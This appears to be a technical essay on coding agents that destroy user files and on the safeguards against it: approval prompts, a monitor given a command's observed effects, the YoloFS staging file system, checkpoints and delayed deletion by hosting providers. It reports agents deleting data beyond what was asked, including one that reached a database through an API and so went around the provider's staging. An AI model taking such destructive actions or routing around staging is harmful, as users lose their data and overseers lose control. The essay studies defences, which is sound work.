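Either the path or the item count would reveal a command aimed at the whole shop folder. The line about the container shows whether the agent is emptying the folder or deleting it. From the last line, the user can judge how much care the decision deserves. A harness could also use that line to skip the question when the files are easy to restore. With fewer prompts, people would probably read a larger share of them.

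The harness has to work out these lines from the command. If the agent writes them, they describe only its plan, $P$, so an agent about to erase a drive by mistake would still report 813 files.

Existing products show parts of this:

| Prompt | Resolved path | Item count | Whether the container survives | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, in the "hello" example | Only the path in the command | No | No | No |
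| Claude Code, critical paths | Yes | No | No | No |
| GNU `rm -I` | No | Only the names on the command line | No | No |
| Windows `del` on a folder | Yes | No | Only implied, by a star after the path | No |
| Terraform's plan | Names each resource | Yes | Yes | No |

Claude Code's prompt for critical paths includes a reason, such as "Dangerous rm operation on critical path", followed by the path. This improves on showing only the command, but it doesn't distinguish the container from its contents. Anthropic explains that on an external drive, Claude Code treats a command to delete everything in a folder as a command to delete the folder. For extra working folders that the user has added, the check applies to emptying the folder but not to deleting it, even though deleting it destroys more.

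Claude Code collects some information about recovery by running `git status` before a command such as `rm -rf` or `git reset --hard`. It then shows the classifier whether the project contains work not saved to Git. This information would be just as useful to a person, but `git status` would normally miss files that Git ignores, which could include the photographs.

Wu and colleagues tested how much seeing a command's effects helps a reviewer. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container, records what changed and gives a short report to a model that approves or blocks the result. For one test, they built 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

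| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without information about a command's effects, the model could prevent harm only by treating every task as suspect. Predicting the effects made it safer but no less suspicious, because the predictions left it unsure. It could tell most of the dangerous tasks from their harmless twins only when it was given the observed effects. In one case, a command that was supposed to update a database also dropped three tables, and the model blocked it because the report of its effects showed the file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. A person could use this kind of clue too.

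The same report helped inside Claude Code. When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. They used GPT-5.6 Luna as the approving model in both cases, so 62.7% isn't the rate for the classifier Anthropic ships. The tasks were also designed to hide the harm from anyone who reads only the command. On another 682 coding tasks with more varied dangers, the rate fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

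Running the command first added only about half a second for each command that Caper allowed. But it works only where the harness can undo the result. PocketOS lost its database through a request to another company's servers, and a trial run of that request would have deleted the volume. For such services, the provider would have to supply the preview by listing what a deletion request would remove before carrying it out.

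## Staged deletion and undo

Caper's reports helped because they showed the reviewing model what a command had done. Staging extends that idea to a whole session. The agent works in what looks like the ordinary file system, while software keeps the agent's changes separate until the user decides whether to make them permanent. The user can then check a list of files instead of predicting a deletion's scope from a line of code. Zhong and colleagues built such a system, YoloFS, alongside their study of 290 reports.

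### "Empty the cache folder" in YoloFS

YoloFS is a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real one. A hook in the harness (Claude Code, Copilot or Gemini) sends the agent's commands through it. In the shop project, the request would go like this:

1. The agent runs `rm -r cache/*`. YoloFS leaves the files on the disk, marks their paths as absent in a map it keeps in memory, and records the deletions in a journal. If the agent lists the folder now, it finds only the hidden file.
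2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the list includes something unexpected, such as the photographs, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try a different command.
4. When the agent has finished, the user reviews the net changes from the whole session and can commit them, discard them or leave them for later. YoloFS rejects any attempt by the agent to commit.
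5. If the user commits, YoloFS deletes the files from the disk.

In the earlier notation, the list shows $C$ while it is still reversible, so the agent can compare $C$ with $P$ and the user can compare it with $U$. The wording of the command no longer matters, since `find -delete`, a Python script and `make clean` have the same effect if they delete the same files. The list also separates renamed files from deleted ones. For "get rid of the extra folder", the user could check whether the agent had moved the files up a level before removing the folder.

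Staging also delays the deletion's intended effect. The files take up space until the user commits the deletion, and the shop's website, which runs outside YoloFS, keeps using the old cache. An owner trying to fix a stale page would have to commit before seeing any difference.

Linux already had OverlayFS, which keeps changes in a separate layer above the untouched files. But a single layer holds only the combined result of all the commands. Undoing them one at a time requires a new layer for each, which slows file lookups. When Zhong and colleagues tested OverlayFS, it failed at about 50 snapshots, too few for a long session. YoloFS keeps one current map and stores the history in the journal, so extra snapshots don't slow ordinary work. To go back, it replays the journal up to the chosen point. The journal also keeps abandoned attempts, so the user can find out later that the agent deleted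 the photographs and then restored them.

Some actions can't be undone, such as reading a password. YoloFS therefore prompts the user for permission before a command accesses certain locations, which include the home folder by default. The request shows the path and the operation. With GPT-5.6's `$HOME` mistake, the user would have seen a request about the real home folder, whatever the variable was supposed to hold. Even if the user had allowed it out of habit, YoloFS would have staged the deletion.

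### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did something destructive. For example, a linter, a tool that checks code for mistakes, deleted source files, and a cleanup script also removed the README. Nobody told the agents to look for damage. In three tasks, the agent could read the whole script beforehand. In five, the destructive code was hidden behind a Makefile or a chain of scripts, and in the last three it was inside a compiled program with no source code.

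The table gives these results along with those from 112 routine tasks.

| Harness and model | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Routine tasks completed | Questions to the user per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS, Sonnet 4.6 | 8 corrected by the agent, 3 left for the user | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 damaged, 1 question to the user | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 11 questions to the user | 100% | 0.4 |
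| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 damaged, 1 question to the user | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 9 damaged, 2 commands not run | 75% | 2.2 |

In the linter task, Claude saw that two files were missing, reasoned that this was unusual for a linting tool, and returned to the earlier snapshot. In three other tasks, it saw the changes and accepted them. In one, the deploy script copied the source code to `staging/` and then deleted `src/`, which Claude noticed but treated as normal for a deployment. In the other two, the command changed configuration files, and Claude judged the new contents to be what the task required. YoloFS still held all three sets of changes, so a user could have rejected them.

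We don't know whether a user would have rejected them, because a program played the user in these tests. Zhong and colleagues don't count Codex's 11 questions as successes, since a user who sees only the command might well approve it. The same caution applies to the three staged cases. A list that includes `src/` is much more informative than a command, but the user still has to notice the entry and object.

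Zhong and colleagues kept the projects between 10 and 41 lines of code so that agents could detect the damage more easily. A missing README would be easier to overlook among thousands of changed files. The models are from early 2026 or before, and newer ones might do better with or without YoloFS.

### Questions on routine work

Each of the 112 routine tasks involved one operation, such as deleting a folder or clearing a file, on a path inside the project, outside it or through a link. Most of the reduction in prompts came from work inside the project, where YoloFS never prompted the user and Claude Code on its own did so 0.8 times per task. Outside the project, YoloFS prompted the user 0.9 times per task and Claude Code 1.1 times. Codex prompted the user as rarely as YoloFS overall, but it made more tool calls (1.8 per task against 1.1) because it tried commands in its sandbox first.

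The count covers only the points where the agent can't continue without the user, so it leaves out the review at the end. Adding one review per task would raise YoloFS's figure from 0.4 to 1.4, well above Claude Code's 0.9. That comparison would be harsh on YoloFS, though, because in ordinary work one review could cover dozens of commands. The tested version of Claude Code still asked about most shell commands, and now that auto mode is the default, YoloFS would probably save fewer questions.

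### What a staged list leaves open

Someone still has to check the list of changes, and it can be long. In a performance test based on work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS took 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files, far more than anyone could check. Even in the shop project, the list has more than 800 deleted items, and the only differences between `rm -r cache/*` and `rm -r cache` are the hidden file and the folder itself. Grouping the files by folder and showing counts would make the photographs hard to miss. Without that, users could develop the same approval fatigue with the final list as with the prompts.

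A misread request is harder for the agent to catch than a wrong path. An agent that meant to clear 813 files can tell something is wrong if the list shows 3,253. But if the owner said "delete the cache" and wanted to keep the folder, an agent that planned to delete both will find exactly what it expected. The 8 corrections may therefore overstate how well agents would catch their own misreadings. Missing files are clearly an error after running a linter, but after a deletion request they look like success. Claude did object to the loss of the README in the cleanup script case, which is some evidence the other way, though a README is obviously not clutter.

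YoloFS also can't hold back a request to another computer. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume through Railway's API, so the journal would have had no deletion to record. Even on the user's own computer, a `DROP TABLE` would take effect at once if the database server was already running outside YoloFS. YoloFS may not cover "wipe the drive" either, since formatting acts on the device underneath the file system. It runs only on Linux, while many of the whole-drive losses happened on Windows.

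Some hosting companies stage changes themselves. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's dashboard collects changes to a project and applies none of them until the user clicks "deploy". The PocketOS agent bypassed this staging by using the API directly. Staging works only if the agent cannot reach the data another way, which is why YoloFS replaces the agent's entire view of the file system.

*Planarian* (2026) proposes snapshots that cover local files, running programs and remote services together, even when a service has no snapshot feature of its own. If an agent creates a file and registers it in a database, undoing only the file would leave the database with a record of a missing file. Restoring both fixes that, but no snapshot can recall an email that a customer has already read. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory and state, found some form of rollback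 in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer covered undoing outside effects such as payments and deletions.

### Trash folders and checkpoints

Moving files to a trash folder is a simple form of staging. A user can tell the agent to use one of the command-line trash tools that ArchWiki lists and add a rule that blocks `rm`. When Claude Code deleted years of teaching resources during a reorganisation, a trash folder would have kept them until someone emptied it. A trash folder wouldn't have helped the Copilot user whose files disappeared during the setup of a web tool, because that program deleted them itself. On Linux, the main trash folder is normally inside the home folder, so a stray `rm -rf ~` deletes it too.

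Many coding tools also save checkpoints, earlier versions of files that the user can return to, but these often miss deletions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's checkpoints cover only changes made with its editing tools, so rewinding can't restore a file that the agent deleted with `rm`. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that VS Code's list of edits also leaves out changes made by terminal commands. This is a serious gap, since an earlier version of Zhong and colleagues' paper attributed 65% of the damage in their reports to shell commands.

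The table compares five tools, using their analysis and documentation from Anthropic, Cursor, Google, GitHub and Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

| Tool | What a checkpoint covers | A file deleted by a shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed with its editing tools | Stays lost |
| Cursor | Changes made with its built-in tools | Stays lost |
| Gemini CLI | The project's files when the user approves a file edit | Returns if an earlier checkpoint has it |
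| Copilot CLI | The workspace at each of the user's prompts | Returns if it existed at that prompt |
| Replit | Project files and connected databases | Returns if an earlier checkpoint has it |

Copilot CLI's snapshots would have helped the user who lost a day's work when Copilot deleted a directory instead of renaming it. GitHub says the program takes a snapshot before doing anything else with a prompt, so the snapshot would have included the lost work.

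But rewinding the whole workspace can delete too much. GitHub warns that it also reverts the user's own edits and deletes every file created since the snapshot. If the shop received 20 new photographs while the agent was working, rewinding this way to undo the agent's mistake would delete them too. A user who says "undo that" usually means only the agent's changes.

Checkpoints also tend to cover only files inside the project. Kiro, another coding tool, doesn't track files outside the working directory, so its checkpoints couldn't restore the rest of a home folder after the tilde mistake.

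### Git

Git works with any agent, but it protects only what someone has committed, so it couldn't restore the shop's photographs if the owner had set Git to ignore them. Zhong and colleagues point out that it also doesn't cover files outside the project.

Where the history is stored matters too. After Claude Code's interrupted build-folder deletion, Git could probably have restored all committed files. In the similar case where the deletion also removed `.git`, regularly copying the commits to another computer would have saved most or all of them. The agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to delete that copy.

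### Delayed deletion by hosting providers

A hosting provider can protect data from requests that a local file system can't intercept. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes how the company schedules a deletion, emails the administrators and destroys the volume after 48 hours unless one of them cancels. The published code skipped the delay unless a request identified both a user and a reviewed set of changes. A direct API request probably had no such set of changes, which would explain why the delay didn't protect PocketOS.

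Under Railway's current rules, Crane would have had until Sunday to cancel the PocketOS deletion himself, instead of waiting for the company to recover the data. Railway emails the cancellation link to the administrators, according to a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. The volume is frozen until someone uses the link, so nobody can check what files are on it before then.

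A delayed deletion can also look like a failed one. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes how Railway's API reported a successful deletion but the volume stayed in the list. Meirelon assumed the request had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could make the same assumption and try something more forceful, as Cursor's agent did when Windows had locked the files. A reply stating that the volume was due for deletion in 48 hours would prevent this.

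Providers differ widely in how long they allow for undoing a deletion. NetApp keeps deleted volumes for at least 12 hours by default. AWS's Recycle Bin lets customers choose the period. The *Recycle Bin API Reference* (2026) lists storage volumes, their snapshots and machine images, but not hosted databases like the one DataTalks.Club lost. Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that deletion can't be undone.

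Neither wiping a volume nor dropping every table in its database triggers Railway's delay. For dropped tables, Railway offers point-in-time recovery, which continuously archives changes to a PostgreSQL database and can rebuild it as it was just before the `DROP TABLE`. The rebuilt copy appears beside the original, so the user can check it before switching over. Recovery works only if the user turned the feature on before the accident, and the archive goes back about four weeks.
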